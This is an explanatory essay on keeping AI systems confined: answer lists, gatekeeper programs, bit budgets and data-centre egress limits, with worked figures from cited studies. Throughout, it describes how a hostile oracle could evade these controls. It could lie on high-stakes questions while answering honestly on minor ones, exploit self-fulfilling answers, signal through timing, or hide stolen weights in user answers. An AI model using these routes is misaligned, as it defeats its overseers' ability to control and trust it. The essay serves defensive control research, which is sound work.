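The keepers can also read each entry and consider what would happen if the oracle chose it. They have to do this even when there are only two entries, because "yes" is a dangerous answer to "Should we connect you to the internet?" *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, a forum post that describes much the same design, warns that if any listed answer would free the AI and let it take over, the AI will pick it.

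An answer may be dangerous because of what it leads people to do. In one of Wei Dai's entries to *Contest*, people write a list of actions, the oracle picks one, the people carry it out, and judges later reward the oracle based on the consequences. Another commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle does better by recommending a different action, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward. Every action on the list might look harmless to someone who doesn't know about the hostile AI.

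### Asking a question through the reward

Alice doesn't have to put her question into words, because the list and the reward define it. In Armstrong's example, L is a list of companies, and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company's stock after a year, with 1 for the best. The oracle's reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best stock earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the others fall at equal steps in between. With 1,000 companies, the stock in 100th place earns about 0.90.

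A different reward formula makes the oracle answer a different question. If Alice cares mostly about finding the winner, she can use R(o) = 1/r(o), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and only 0.01 for 100th. Suppose one stock is certain to finish 100th, while another has a 10% chance of finishing first and will otherwise finish last. Under the original formula, choosing the first stock earns 0.90 and choosing the second earns an average of 0.10, so the oracle picks the first. Under 1/r(o), the second still earns an average of about 0.10 but the first earns only 0.01, so the oracle picks the second.

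The reward can also depend on Alice's taste. If the oracle can predict how she will score each outcome, she can ask for something she would only recognise when she saw it. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* makes a similar point about truth. The keepers never have to define it, because the oracle only tries to minimise a number they will type in a year later. That goal is unsafe if the AI can reach the keyboard or the person who uses it, so the post requires a physically secure box, no clarifying questions from the oracle and as little observation of it as possible.

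### Answers that affect the outcome

The keepers read the answer before they score it, so the answer can change the result. If the oracle names a stock and thousands of people buy it, the price will rise. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* accepts some of this influence. An oracle that could name the best stock if nobody acted on its answer might manage only a top-ten stock when people do, which is still useful.

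Armstrong says a good question should be "top-answer-preserving". One answer has the highest expected reward if the oracle gives no answer. The question is top-answer-preserving if that answer still comes first when each answer's expected reward is calculated on the assumption that the oracle gives it and people hear it. The answer may affect events as long as it does not change which answer is best.

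The question "Which of these ten asteroids will pass closest to Earth next year?" meets the condition, because the answer does not affect the asteroids' paths. A question about Armstrong's simulated companies can fail it. He trained a small neural network to pick the most profitable of 14 companies, drawn from 26 lettered A to Z. Companies earlier in the alphabet had higher expected profits, such as 22 for B and 19 for E. In one version, naming a company changed its profit, adding 10 for A, C, E and every second letter after that, and subtracting 10 for the rest.

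Suppose B and E are the first two companies on the list. If the network gives no answer, B should do best. If it names B, B's expected profit falls to 12, below E's 19, so the answer is probably wrong. If it names E, E's expected profit rises to 29, so the answer is probably right. The network was less accurate in this version, which Armstrong attributes to the more complicated task.

The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. If keepers publish its answer to "Which of these five banks will fail this year?", customers may rush to withdraw their money from whichever bank it names. The oracle could then name any of the five and be right. Its reward would be the same whichever bank it named, so it could choose for reasons of its own.

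### Comparing the oracle's choice with a random one

The answers to many useful questions have no natural score. If keepers ask which of 1,000 research projects to fund and then fund only the oracle's choice, they have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong's solution is to fund a second project, picked at random from the same list. In *Contest*'s version, the judges compare the two projects after a year and reward the oracle if they think its choice did better, a judgement that can be entirely subjective.

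Keepers might prefer to ask for a forecast for every project and fund the best, but this can reward lying. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives an example in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast leads the keepers to take an action whose outcome is a coin toss, for an expected score of log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the alternative has a 90% chance of failing, an honest forecast for it would score about −0.33 on average, because its outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore gains by making the better action look worse than the alternative, and the keepers don't discover the lie because they never try the better action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several known remedies, including a random choice that gives every action some chance of being picked.

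Armstrong's oracle chooses a project instead of forecasting results, and its reward depends on how that project performs, so it gains nothing by steering the money towards a predictable failure. But the reward depends only on whether the project beats a randomly chosen one, not on the margin. A project that is reliably a little better than average might win 80% of the time. One with a 30% chance of curing a disease, and otherwise no results, would win only about 30% of the time, so the oracle would recommend the first. Keepers who want the cure should base the reward on the margin. They also have to pay for a second project each time and wait a year to learn which did better.

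Two questions shared the low-bandwidth prize in Armstrong's contest, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. One applies the random comparison to a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism of the plan, and the oracle picks one. The people then spend equal time on that one and a random one, and judge which was more useful.

The other, from Wei Dai, asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The allowed answers are coordinates on Earth combined with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Dividing the world's land into squares 10 metres across gives about 1.5 trillion locations, and with ten places to look in each, an answer would carry about 44 bits. Another of Dai's entries asks for the location and type of the worst bug in a program. With 100,000 lines of code and four types of bug, an answer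 carries less than 19 bits, and experts can check it by reading the code.

### What a choice is worth

The value of a choice depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose trusted people supply N candidates whose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the AI always picks the best. If F(y) is the chance that one candidate's quality is below y, the chance that all N are below y is F(y)^N. The best candidate's average quality has to be calculated from this numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two candidates and 1.42 for eight. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives 3.24 for 1,000.

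The AI's choice will therefore average about 0.56 standard deviations above a random pick with 1 bit, 1.4 with 3 bits and 3.2 with 10 bits. If candidates average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the best of two will average about 56, the best of eight about 64 and the best of 1,000 about 82.

Longer lists bring diminishing returns. The gain can't exceed √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or about 1.18 times the square root of the number of bits, so doubling that limit takes four times as many bits. Each extra bit also doubles the number of candidates that people have to write and vet. At an hour each, 1,000 candidates would take one person about half a year. People sometimes have a list already, though, such as a chemical library or a pile of grant applications.

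These figures assume perfect judgement. If the AI's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, its choice from 1,000 candidates gains half as much, about 1.6 standard deviations. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested one-bit choices. They gave models two ideas for the same AI benchmark and asked which had scored higher. A small model they had trained for the task was right 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025 without that training, was right 61.1% of the time. If mistakes were equally likely whether the two scores were close or far apart, the small model's choices would gain about 54% as much as perfect ones, and GPT-5's about 22%.

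People find this task hard too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a trained system that could look up papers clearly beat human experts on ideas about language processing. It was right 77% of the time on the full test set, but only 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. Getting a useful one-bit answer may therefore depend on training the AI for that kind of question, which requires many past cases with known results.

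A hostile AI would pick the worst candidate, which among 1,000 averages 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. Adding candidates increases the harm a hostile AI can do as much as it increases the benefit from an honest one. Keepers should therefore leave out any candidate that would do unacceptable harm if chosen.

### Enforcing the list

A list restricts the AI only if nothing else gets out. The simplest way to enforce it is with a gatekeeper, a small trusted program that compares the AI's output with the list. If the output matches an entry, the program shows the keepers its own copy of that entry. Otherwise it shows a fixed message such as "no valid answer", which counts as one more option. The program should release every answer at a preset time so the AI can't signal through delays.

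The program can also hide intermediate results. Finding the best of 1,024 candidates by comparing two at a time in a knockout tournament takes 1,023 one-bit answers. Keepers who read every answer receive up to 1,023 bits, but they receive only 10 if the program shows them just the winner.

Engineers already use similar filters to protect AI agents from prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one model reads the untrusted text, and a second, which can act, receives only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a vetted list. For each product review, for example, the paper's shopping agent receives a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The bug-fixing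 agent receives the type of bug and the numbers that identify the suspect files and lines.

In tests by Jacob and colleagues, the design stopped all the injected commands, and the agents could still do useful work. The researchers do not try to prevent false values, so a fake review could still earn a high score. They also allow whole numbers of any size, on the grounds that a number cannot be a command. A confined AI needs a stricter rule, because a long enough number can encode any text for a reader who knows the code.

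A gatekeeper can have bugs too. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) show how to rule out some of them by mathematical proof. They treat the AI as a procedure that could return any value of the permitted type, and prove that the surrounding software satisfies its safety rules whichever value the AI returns. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about the AI's training, goals or intelligence.

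Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small program for running AI agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that, whatever sequence of actions the agent requests, it reads files only inside its assigned folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a fixed number of steps. To do this, they wrote an abstract model that obeys these rules and proved that every step of the detailed model matches a permitted step of the abstract one. Dafny then compiled the verified code into Python. An answer list should be easier to verify because its only permitted action is to release entry number i, whereas PocketFlow's agent can request four kinds of action.

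The guarantee holds only if every effect the AI has on the outside world passes through the verified software. If the AI can exploit a flaw in Python, the operating system or the hardware, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover timing or other side channels, and it assumes that Dafny works and that the rules are the right ones.

The last assumption failed in one of their own tests. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs from a template with no place to list the documents a second agent had read. In one version, the model left the template's record of tool calls empty, so the rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list was true only because no calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and it also passed three further checks meant to catch bad specifications. People still have to check that a proved rule restricts what they intended.

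Moon and Varshney also state that their method cannot establish truthfulness. A perfect gatekeeper would guarantee that the keepers see only "yes" or "no", but not that the answer is correct.

### When one false bit is the disaster

Suppose engineers ask a low-bandwidth oracle, "Is this reactor design safe?" The oracle can falsely answer "yes" even though the channel is as narrow as an answer allows and a perfect gatekeeper controls it. It can do so even though the question is, at least roughly, top-answer-preserving, since hearing the answer doesn't change the physics of the design.

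The reward could make an honest answer worthwhile, but the engineers would have trouble calculating the reward because, if they build the reactor only after a "yes", they never find out whether a "no" was correct. They could instead give the oracle a fixed 0.999 points for "no", and for "yes" give it 1 point if the reactor runs safely for ten years or 0 if it has a serious accident. An oracle that cares only about points will then say "yes" only if it puts the risk of an accident below 1 in 1,000. But the engineers must wait up to ten years to score a "yes", and the scheme fails if the oracle gains more from an accident than from the points, for instance because it expects to be released in the confusion.

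A record of correct answers is only limited evidence that an oracle will answer honestly when the stakes are high. Even if it remembers nothing of past sessions, it can tell from the question that a lie about a reactor would do more damage than a lie about a stock, so it could answer truthfully about the stock and lie about the reactor.

The rule for vetting a list requires the keepers to remove any entry that would be disastrous if the AI chose it for the worst possible reason. They must therefore remove "yes" unless the engineers have established for themselves that the design is safe. That leaves only "no", so the keepers cannot ask the question.

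The engineers can finish their own safety review first, then ask the oracle whether the approved design is safe. A "no" sends the design back for more work, and a "yes" changes nothing. A false "no" therefore wastes time and money, but a false "yes" leaves the engineers no worse off than if they had never asked, provided they didn't review the design less carefully because they expected the oracle to catch their mistakes.

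The engineers could also give the oracle a list of 500 components and ask which one to test first. They would then test that component and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice has the more serious fault. A false answer wastes one test, and becomes dangerous only if the engineers treat the other 499 components as safe.

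## Hard limits on the number of output bits

A bit budget is a fixed limit on the total number of bits a confined AI may send out. A budget of B bits allows at most 2^B different messages, so 10 bits allow 1,024. Keepers can use the budget to calculate how much protection a short list of possible messages gives against dangerous ones they haven't recognised.

### What a budget guarantees

Suppose the AI's keepers receive a card with a fixed message instead of the AI's answer, and believe the AI sent it. The card could still cause a disaster by bad luck, for example by naming a course of action that happens to be fatal. Each card the bit budget allows has some probability of causing a disaster, averaged over all the situations the keepers might be in. Let r be the highest of these averages.

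An AI is more dangerous than a card because it can fit its message to facts the keepers don't know. Call those facts s, and let d(m, s) be the probability of disaster if people receive message m when the facts are s. The limit on what the AI can do follows in three steps:

1. The AI knows s and picks the worst message, so its chance of causing a disaster is the largest of the N values of d(m, s).
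2. The largest of N numbers that are all zero or more can't exceed their sum.
3. Averaged over s, each number in the sum is at most r, so the whole sum is at most N × r.

In symbols, with E for the average over s,

P(disaster) ≤ E[max d(m, s)] ≤ Σ E[d(m, s)] ≤ N × r.

If r is one in a billion, a 10-bit budget limits the probability of disaster to about one in a million. With 20 bits, the bound is about one in a thousand. With 30 bits, N is about 1.07 billion and N × r is more than 1, so there is no guarantee. The bound does not depend on how intelligent the AI is.

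Some cases reach the bound exactly. Suppose a vault opens to one code out of a billion, and only the AI knows which. A card with a fixed code has a one in a billion chance of opening the vault. An AI that can send any of 1,024 messages, each naming a different code, succeeds whenever the right code is among them, so its chance is 1,024 in a billion.

When messages differ in risk, the keepers can add up their separate risks instead of multiplying the highest by N. For the question "Is this reactor design safe?", suppose one design in ten has a flaw that would cause a serious accident. A card that always read "yes" would lead to an accident one time in ten, so the bound for the AI's one-bit answer is at least 10%. A small bit budget therefore protects well only when a fixed message would almost never do harm.

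The bound assumes that the AI has no other channel, that the keepers have counted every message and that they know r. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that r is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion harmless trials in realistic conditions. They could instead list the ways a message might lead to disaster and estimate how likely each one is, but the total would leave out any they hadn't thought of. The value of r rises as readers come to trust the AI and act on its answers more readily. Underestimating r by a factor of 1,000 has about the same effect on the bound as leaving 10 bits out of the count.

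### The matching theorem on leaked secrets

Computer security has an equivalent result, based on a measure of leakage that Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) explains the measure using an attacker who has one try at guessing a secret. The measure divides the attacker's chance of success after seeing a program's output by the chance beforehand. An attacker guessing a random four-digit PIN starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the program reveals the last digit, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 10, which equals the program's number of possible outputs.

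That match is an instance of a general limit. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives a formula for the most a program can leak by this measure, in bits:

capacity = log2 Σ max p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability of output y when the secret is x. For each output, one takes the highest such probability over all secrets, then adds up the results. No probability exceeds 1, so a program with N outputs has a capacity of at most log2 N bits and can multiply the attacker's chance by at most N.

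The same work cites the "miracle" theorem, which extends the limit to attackers with other goals. A gain function gives the attacker's reward for each action and secret. It can describe, for example, an attacker who gets several guesses or needs only part of the secret, as in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016). Under the theorem, no gain function allows more leakage than the capacity. The theorem gives the N × r bound if the secret is what the AI knows, the action is the message it sends, and the gain is the probability of disaster.

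*Self-Defense* (2024) points out that a limit on capacity holds whatever the attacker knew beforehand. It also distinguishes between an attacker guessing a password because the user chose a weak one and guessing it because the system leaked information about it. A high r corresponds to the weak password, and no bit budget can correct it.

A budget has to limit the number of possible messages, not the average information they carry. Suppose one program always reveals the first bit of a random 20-bit password, while another reveals the whole password one time in 20 and otherwise sends a blank. By Shannon's measure, both leak one bit on average. But a thief's chance of guessing the password is about 1 in 524,000 with the first program and slightly over 1 in 20 with the second. The second program has more than a million possible outputs, so a budget that counts possible messages would count it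 as using 20 bits.

### Silence and timing as messages

Silence and timing also count toward the limit on output bits. If a "yes" or "no" can arrive in any of 60 minutes, there are 2 × 60 = 120 combinations of answer and minute. Silence brings the total to 121 possible messages, or 6.9 bits. If each message has a one in a billion risk, the bound on the total risk is 121 in a billion, instead of 2 in a billion for the answer alone.

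The count also depends on how precisely anyone outside can measure when the answer arrives. If people can tell which second it arrived in, the AI can choose among 7,201 messages, which is 12.8 bits. If a log records milliseconds, the AI can choose among about 7.2 million, or 22.8 bits.

A gatekeeper program that releases every answer at the end of the hour limits the AI to three possible outputs: "yes", "no" and silence. If the program also shows "no" whenever it has received no valid answer, the output is only one bit. The keepers then can't tell a crash from a real "no", which is acceptable if "no" is the cautious answer. The program must run on a machine the AI can't slow down or break into, or the AI could control the release time.

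The possible answers are harder to count when answers are longer. One commenter on Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) suggested letting a weaker, trusted model specify the form of the answer it wants, and using a program to count the strings that fit. For instance, a form of three capital letters allows 17,576 strings, or 14.1 bits.

The commenter also suggested counting bits by how unlikely the trusted model finds an answer. If the trusted model gives "yes" a 90% probability, "yes" counts as 0.15 bits and "no" as 3.3. This can still strictly limit the number of possible answers. If an answer counts as at most B bits, the trusted model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 2^B. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are at most 2^B such answers. A 20-bit limit would therefore allow at most about a million answers, although a predictable one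 could be a whole paragraph. The commenter would cut off an answer at the point where it exceeded the limit, but the shortened answers would be extra messages. Withholding the whole answer and showing a fixed notice would be safer, because that adds only one message.

### The size of what must stay inside

Whether an output limit can keep data in depends on the size of the data. The table compares four things an AI or a thief might send out, using an example limit of 100 GB a day. The adapter is a small file that adjusts a public model for a private purpose.

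| What must stay inside | Typical size | Time to send at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 TB (8 trillion bits) | 10 days |
| Private adapter | 100 MB (800 million bits) | 86 seconds |
| Short program | 10 KB (80,000 bits) | 0.009 seconds |
| Sentence | 50 bytes (400 bits) | 0.00004 seconds |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Copying them out is the one case where r is easy to estimate. The weights contain trillions of unpredictable bits, so the chance that a fixed message reproduces them by luck is practically zero. If the budget is even 100 bits too small for an exact copy, the AI has less than one chance in 10^30 of sending one. But a thief would accept an inexact copy, so the keepers need to know the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

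Neither r nor the smallest dangerous size is known for a harmful sentence. A 10-bit output is much too short to spell out a new sentence, but it can select one of 1,024 sentences that the readers already have.

### Egress limits on data centres

AI companies protect their weights with egress limits, a much looser kind of bit budget that caps how much data can leave a data centre in a given time. The cap applies equally to a human thief and to an AI trying to copy itself.

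In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued for such limits. Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small compared with ordinary network traffic, but model weights are very large. Greenblatt imagined a future 100 TB model writing a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. If the text could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would total about 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. The company could therefore cap the total data sent over the model's lifetime at less than the size of its weights, and even an attacker who controlled every computer behind the limit could not send the model out over the network.

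The compression relies on a weaker model that the company can accept losing. An inner data centre holds the strong model, and an outer one holds a copy of the weak model and serves users. The strong model writes an answer, and the inner centre encodes it using the weak model's predictions. A token takes one bit if the weak model gave it a 50% probability, and about 0.1 bits if the probability was 93%. The outer centre uses its copy of the weak model to recover the exact text. Users' questions don't count towards the limit because they travel inwards, and reasoning and rejected drafts don't have to count because they can stay inside.

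In an experiment for the post, Fabien Roger compressed small models' answers to less than one bit per token, but Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up as much space as the model.

An attacker trying to avoid notice could use only part of the permitted traffic, because sending large amounts of fake text for weeks would be conspicuous. The attacker would probably have to hide data in answers to real users, who might notice if the quality fell. Greenblatt also suggested regularly shuffling the model's neurons, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes pieces of the model stolen at different times hard to fit together.

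The limit needs protection. Greenblatt proposed a building with one entrance, searches of everyone leaving, and several independent devices measuring the traffic on outgoing cables that physically could not carry data quickly. Timing signals would have to count towards the total, which might require securing the computers that operate the cables too.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break the building's physical security. He gave compression and upload limits about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Attackers might still carry a drive out of the building, compress the weights, or use the model inside the data centre without stealing it.

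Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) calls these controls "preliminary" and "experimental" but gives no figure for the limit. To set them up, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It expected eventually to lower the limits enough that an attacker would have great difficulty taking the weights before being noticed. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw egress limits as a step towards that.

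Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claims only that egress limits make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The company does not claim that its security programme can stop sophisticated insiders or states using new methods of attack. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary on ai.rud.is, egress limits were still among the ten controls the company listed that summer. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps.

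By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could also help with egress limits, because an attacker who hides data in the model's answers usually has to alter those answers.

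### How much time compression buys

Rinberg's post estimates how long an egress limit would delay an attacker trying to steal a model. It assumes that a company has a 1 TB model and sends users 1 TB of text a day. The limit can't be lower than this normal traffic, so an attacker who took over the whole connection could steal the model in one day.

Compressing a model's output allows a lower limit on the number of bits. Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on real conversations between people and chatbots. A small language model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, which they translate into 5 days of protection. Adding adapters trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10 days. Gzip, a standard compression program, only reduced the same tokenised text to 77%. Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it would extend the protection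 to about 20 days. The paper's ten-question scheme could give 250 days if it worked every time.

The 5-day and 10-day figures assume that users receive exactly the same text as before, which requires the models at both ends to make identical predictions. Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can ruin the decoding. The 20-day figure assumes that users will accept a shorter answer. Tests on mathematics and programming problems support this assumption, but shortened medical advice could leave out a warning the reader needs.

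The starting figure of 1 TB a day is a rough guess, and its calculation contains an error. Rinberg's post starts from about a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. At two bytes each, these take up 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. It then assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the error corrected, the result is 4 TB a day, and the limit provides a delay of only six hours.

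A commenter thought output was closer to a tenth of all tokens, which would bring the corrected figure back to 0.8 TB. The commenter also used Google's published traffic and the reported sizes of xAI's Grok models to estimate that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and that a model is 1 to 10 TB in size. Rinberg largely agreed. Across those ranges, sending out a whole model under a limit on uncompressed output could take from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

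Another commenter objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. On this view, how well the limit works depends on how much spare capacity it leaves for busy periods and how long an obvious attack can continue before someone stops it. If normal traffic is 1 TB a day and the limit is 2 TB, an attacker can take a 1 TB model in a day without displacing any users' answers, so the company would have to notice the extra traffic rather than failed requests.

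Rinberg agreed that the limit would need some spare capacity, and suggested a type of rate limiter that allows short bursts but enforces a strict daily total. An attacker who could use only a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long to steal the model. The limit is meant to make a theft take days, so that the company has time to detect and stop it. It has to cover the whole data centre, because an attacker who controlled 10,000 servers could otherwise send a small piece of the model from each.

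The delay shrinks if the attacker can also compress the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their original size would cut a 20-day delay to five days. The limit protects smaller secrets much less. Rinberg calculates that an attacker could extract a 100 MB private adapter in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 GB a day.

Egress limits do not restrict the content of short messages. Rinberg states that the compression schemes do not stop users from making dangerous requests, and harmful instructions compress like any other text. Instead of stealing the weights, an attacker could also have the model write a 10 KB piece of malware inside the data centre and send out only that. A limit of 1 TB a day allows 20 billion sentences of 50 bytes. Even if compression allowed the limit to be cut to a twentieth, a billion such sentences could still be sent each day.

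## How much ability ten bits can carry

A 10-bit budget allows only 1,024 different messages, which gives good protection if each message is very unlikely to do harm. Rinberg and colleagues tested how much help ten bits can carry, using two of Anthropic's models from late 2025. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question with "yes" or "no", and Haiku then revised its solution.

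One task was to write a Python function that takes a list of groups of numbers and finds the largest difference between numbers in the same group. Haiku misread the task and compared numbers from different groups. It asked Opus whether the function should use the largest and smallest values anywhere in the list, and Opus answered "no". Haiku then corrected the function without Opus writing any of the code.

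### Why only the answers leave

Ten written questions take up far more than ten bits, but Opus's side doesn't have to send them out, because two identical copies of Haiku should write the same questions when given the same problem and settings. One copy runs inside the barrier, next to Opus, and the other runs outside. The problem goes in, Opus answers the inner copy's questions, and only the ten answers come out. The outer copy matches them to its own questions and revises its solution.

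This breaks down if the copies behave differently. Tiny numerical differences between machines can change a question, and Haiku may then apply a "yes" to something Opus never confirmed. Rinberg and colleagues suggest sending the outer copy's questions in through a data diode, which keeps the output at ten bits. They also tested compressing the whole exchange and sending it out, which took 8,132 bytes for ninety exchanges, or about 720 bits each. That is still small compared with a full answer from Opus. But if a confined AI could tamper with the exchange before it left, it could choose among 2^720 possible messages instead of 1,024, and the bit budget would no longer guarantee anything.

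### Haiku as its own adviser

The main score, the recovery rate, is the share of problems that Haiku solved after the ten questions, counting only those that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right on their first attempts. Rinberg and colleagues report recovery rates of 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The ten bits replaced full answers from Opus, which could carry at most about 2,700 to 18,000 bits, depending on the benchmark.

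Some of the improvement may come from Haiku going over its work again rather than from Opus's answers. The researchers therefore ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions. In a third version, Opus wrote and answered the questions, and Haiku revised the solution as before. The table gives the recovery rates in per cent, averaged over three trials, and the difference between the two versions in which Haiku wrote the questions.

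| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Difference | Opus writes and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | +4.2 | 27.6 |
| MATH algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | −1.1 | 31.0 |
| MATH geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | +9.2 | 37.3 |
| MATH number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | +5.5 | 63.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 31.1 |
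| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | −3.9 | 9.8 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | +1.5 | 51.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 | 13.1 |

Over all 557 problems, these rates come to about 118 recoveries with Opus answering and 107 with Haiku answering. Haiku made about nine-tenths as many recoveries without receiving any bits from Opus, so most of the headline result came from self-checking.

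The transcripts support this. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that Opus answered "yes" to every question in 31% of the recoveries, so ten yeses fixed in advance would have had the same effect. In another 37%, most of the answers were "yes", but one or two corrected a particular misunderstanding, as in the Python example.

In at least two of the five successful transcripts that Rinberg and colleagues print, Haiku reached the right answer even though Opus gave it false answers. In a shopping problem, Haiku asked whether $5 of food and $11 of taxed goods made a correct total of $16. Opus said "no", but Haiku still gave $16, which was the right answer.

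The other problem is to count the polynomials x³ + ax² + bx + c that meet a certain condition, where each coefficient is a whole number from −20 to 20. Haiku asked whether c could take all 41 values for each valid choice of a and b, and Opus said "no". The right answer was "yes", because c cancels out of the condition. There are 18 valid choices of a and b, so the correct total is 18 × 41 = 738. The researchers credit Opus with correcting a critical error here, but the correct total depends on the assumption that Opus rejected.

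Self-checking also helps small models in other experiments. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a self-criticism step raised a small Qwen model's score from 55.6% to 58.0% on one mathematics test and from 27.5% to 32.5% on another. But the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can't use self-criticism to find a fact it never learned. That may be why Haiku recovered so little by itself on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge.

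Some recoveries were probably just luck on a second attempt. Haiku retried 39 AIME problems that it had solved the first time and, without any questions, got 59% of them wrong. If it is that inconsistent on problems it can solve, it must also solve some problems on a retry that it failed at first.

Opus's answers can also stop Haiku from changing a solution that was already right, a benefit the recovery rate leaves out. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on 150 geometry problems that Haiku had solved. Haiku spoiled 17.3% of its correct solutions when it answered its own questions, but only 11.3% when Opus answered them. If the reported rates held across all 479 geometry problems, Haiku alone would fix about 64 wrong solutions and spoil about 50 right ones, a net gain of 14. With Opus, it would fix about 75 and spoil about 33, a net gain of 42. This estimate is rough because the test of spoiled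 solutions used a variant that could stop after five questions. Still, at least in geometry, Opus's ten bits seem to have helped more than the recovery rate alone indicates.

### Better questions and more questions

Letting Opus write the questions as well raised the total to about 141 recoveries. Most of the increase came from MBPP, where the recovery rate rose from 37.9% to 51.5%, and Humanity's Last Exam, where it rose from 7.9% to 13.1%. Haiku's questions were often poor. On programming tasks, it tended to ask about unusual inputs or coding style when the bug was somewhere else. On an algebra problem, it asked about each step of a solution that started from the wrong set-up, and Opus confirmed every step.

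This version no longer fits into ten bits, because Haiku can't reproduce the questions Opus wrote and their text has to cross the barrier too. If Opus were untrusted, it could put an argument or a hidden instruction into a question. Rinberg and colleagues included this version to show what a small model might achieve if it asked better questions. They suggest training small models on successful exchanges, which would improve the questions without letting the large model write them.

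Asking more questions barely helped. When Opus answered 100 questions, Haiku recovered about 122 of the 557 problems, four more than with ten questions. Haiku recovered 117 when it answered all 100 itself. The extra 90 bits also raised the number of possible messages from about a thousand to about 10^30.

A small model that knows only that √17 lies between 4 and 5 can find its first five decimal places with yes-or-no questions. It can ask whether √17 is above 4.5, then keep halving the range. There are 100,000 possible sets of five decimal places, so 17 questions are enough. The researchers use this example to argue that no series of yes-or-no questions can solve some problems if the small model lacks the necessary knowledge. That is too pessimistic for a number, but halving doesn't help a model that can't list the possibilities, such as one that has never heard of the theorem it needs.

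Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent its answer in ten bits, and Haiku could have copied every correct one instead of recovering 6.9% of the problems. A GPQA question has four options, so two bits would be enough. The low recovery rates on these benchmarks reflect poor use of the ten bits, and better protocols could transmit much more of Opus's ability in the same number of bits.

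### How far to trust the numbers

The top of the headline range, 72%, comes from number theory, which had only 12 suitable problems, so a single problem changes that score by eight points. GPQA had 15 suitable problems. Even the largest difference in the table, in geometry, amounts to fewer than five problems.

Rinberg and colleagues write in the main text that the answering model saw the correct answer, but in an appendix they write that it used its own solution. Neither a confined AI nor its keepers would have an answer key. If the answering model also had one in the control, some of the control's recoveries came from the key rather than from self-checking.

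They did test a variant without the correct answer, using up to 150 problems per benchmark that Haiku had first got wrong, including some that Opus also failed. This variant is the closest of their tests to real use, and Opus's answers led to almost no more recoveries than Haiku's, with average recovery rates of 22.0% and 21.9%. However, a judge model could stop the exchange early, which may have reduced the benefit of Opus's answers.

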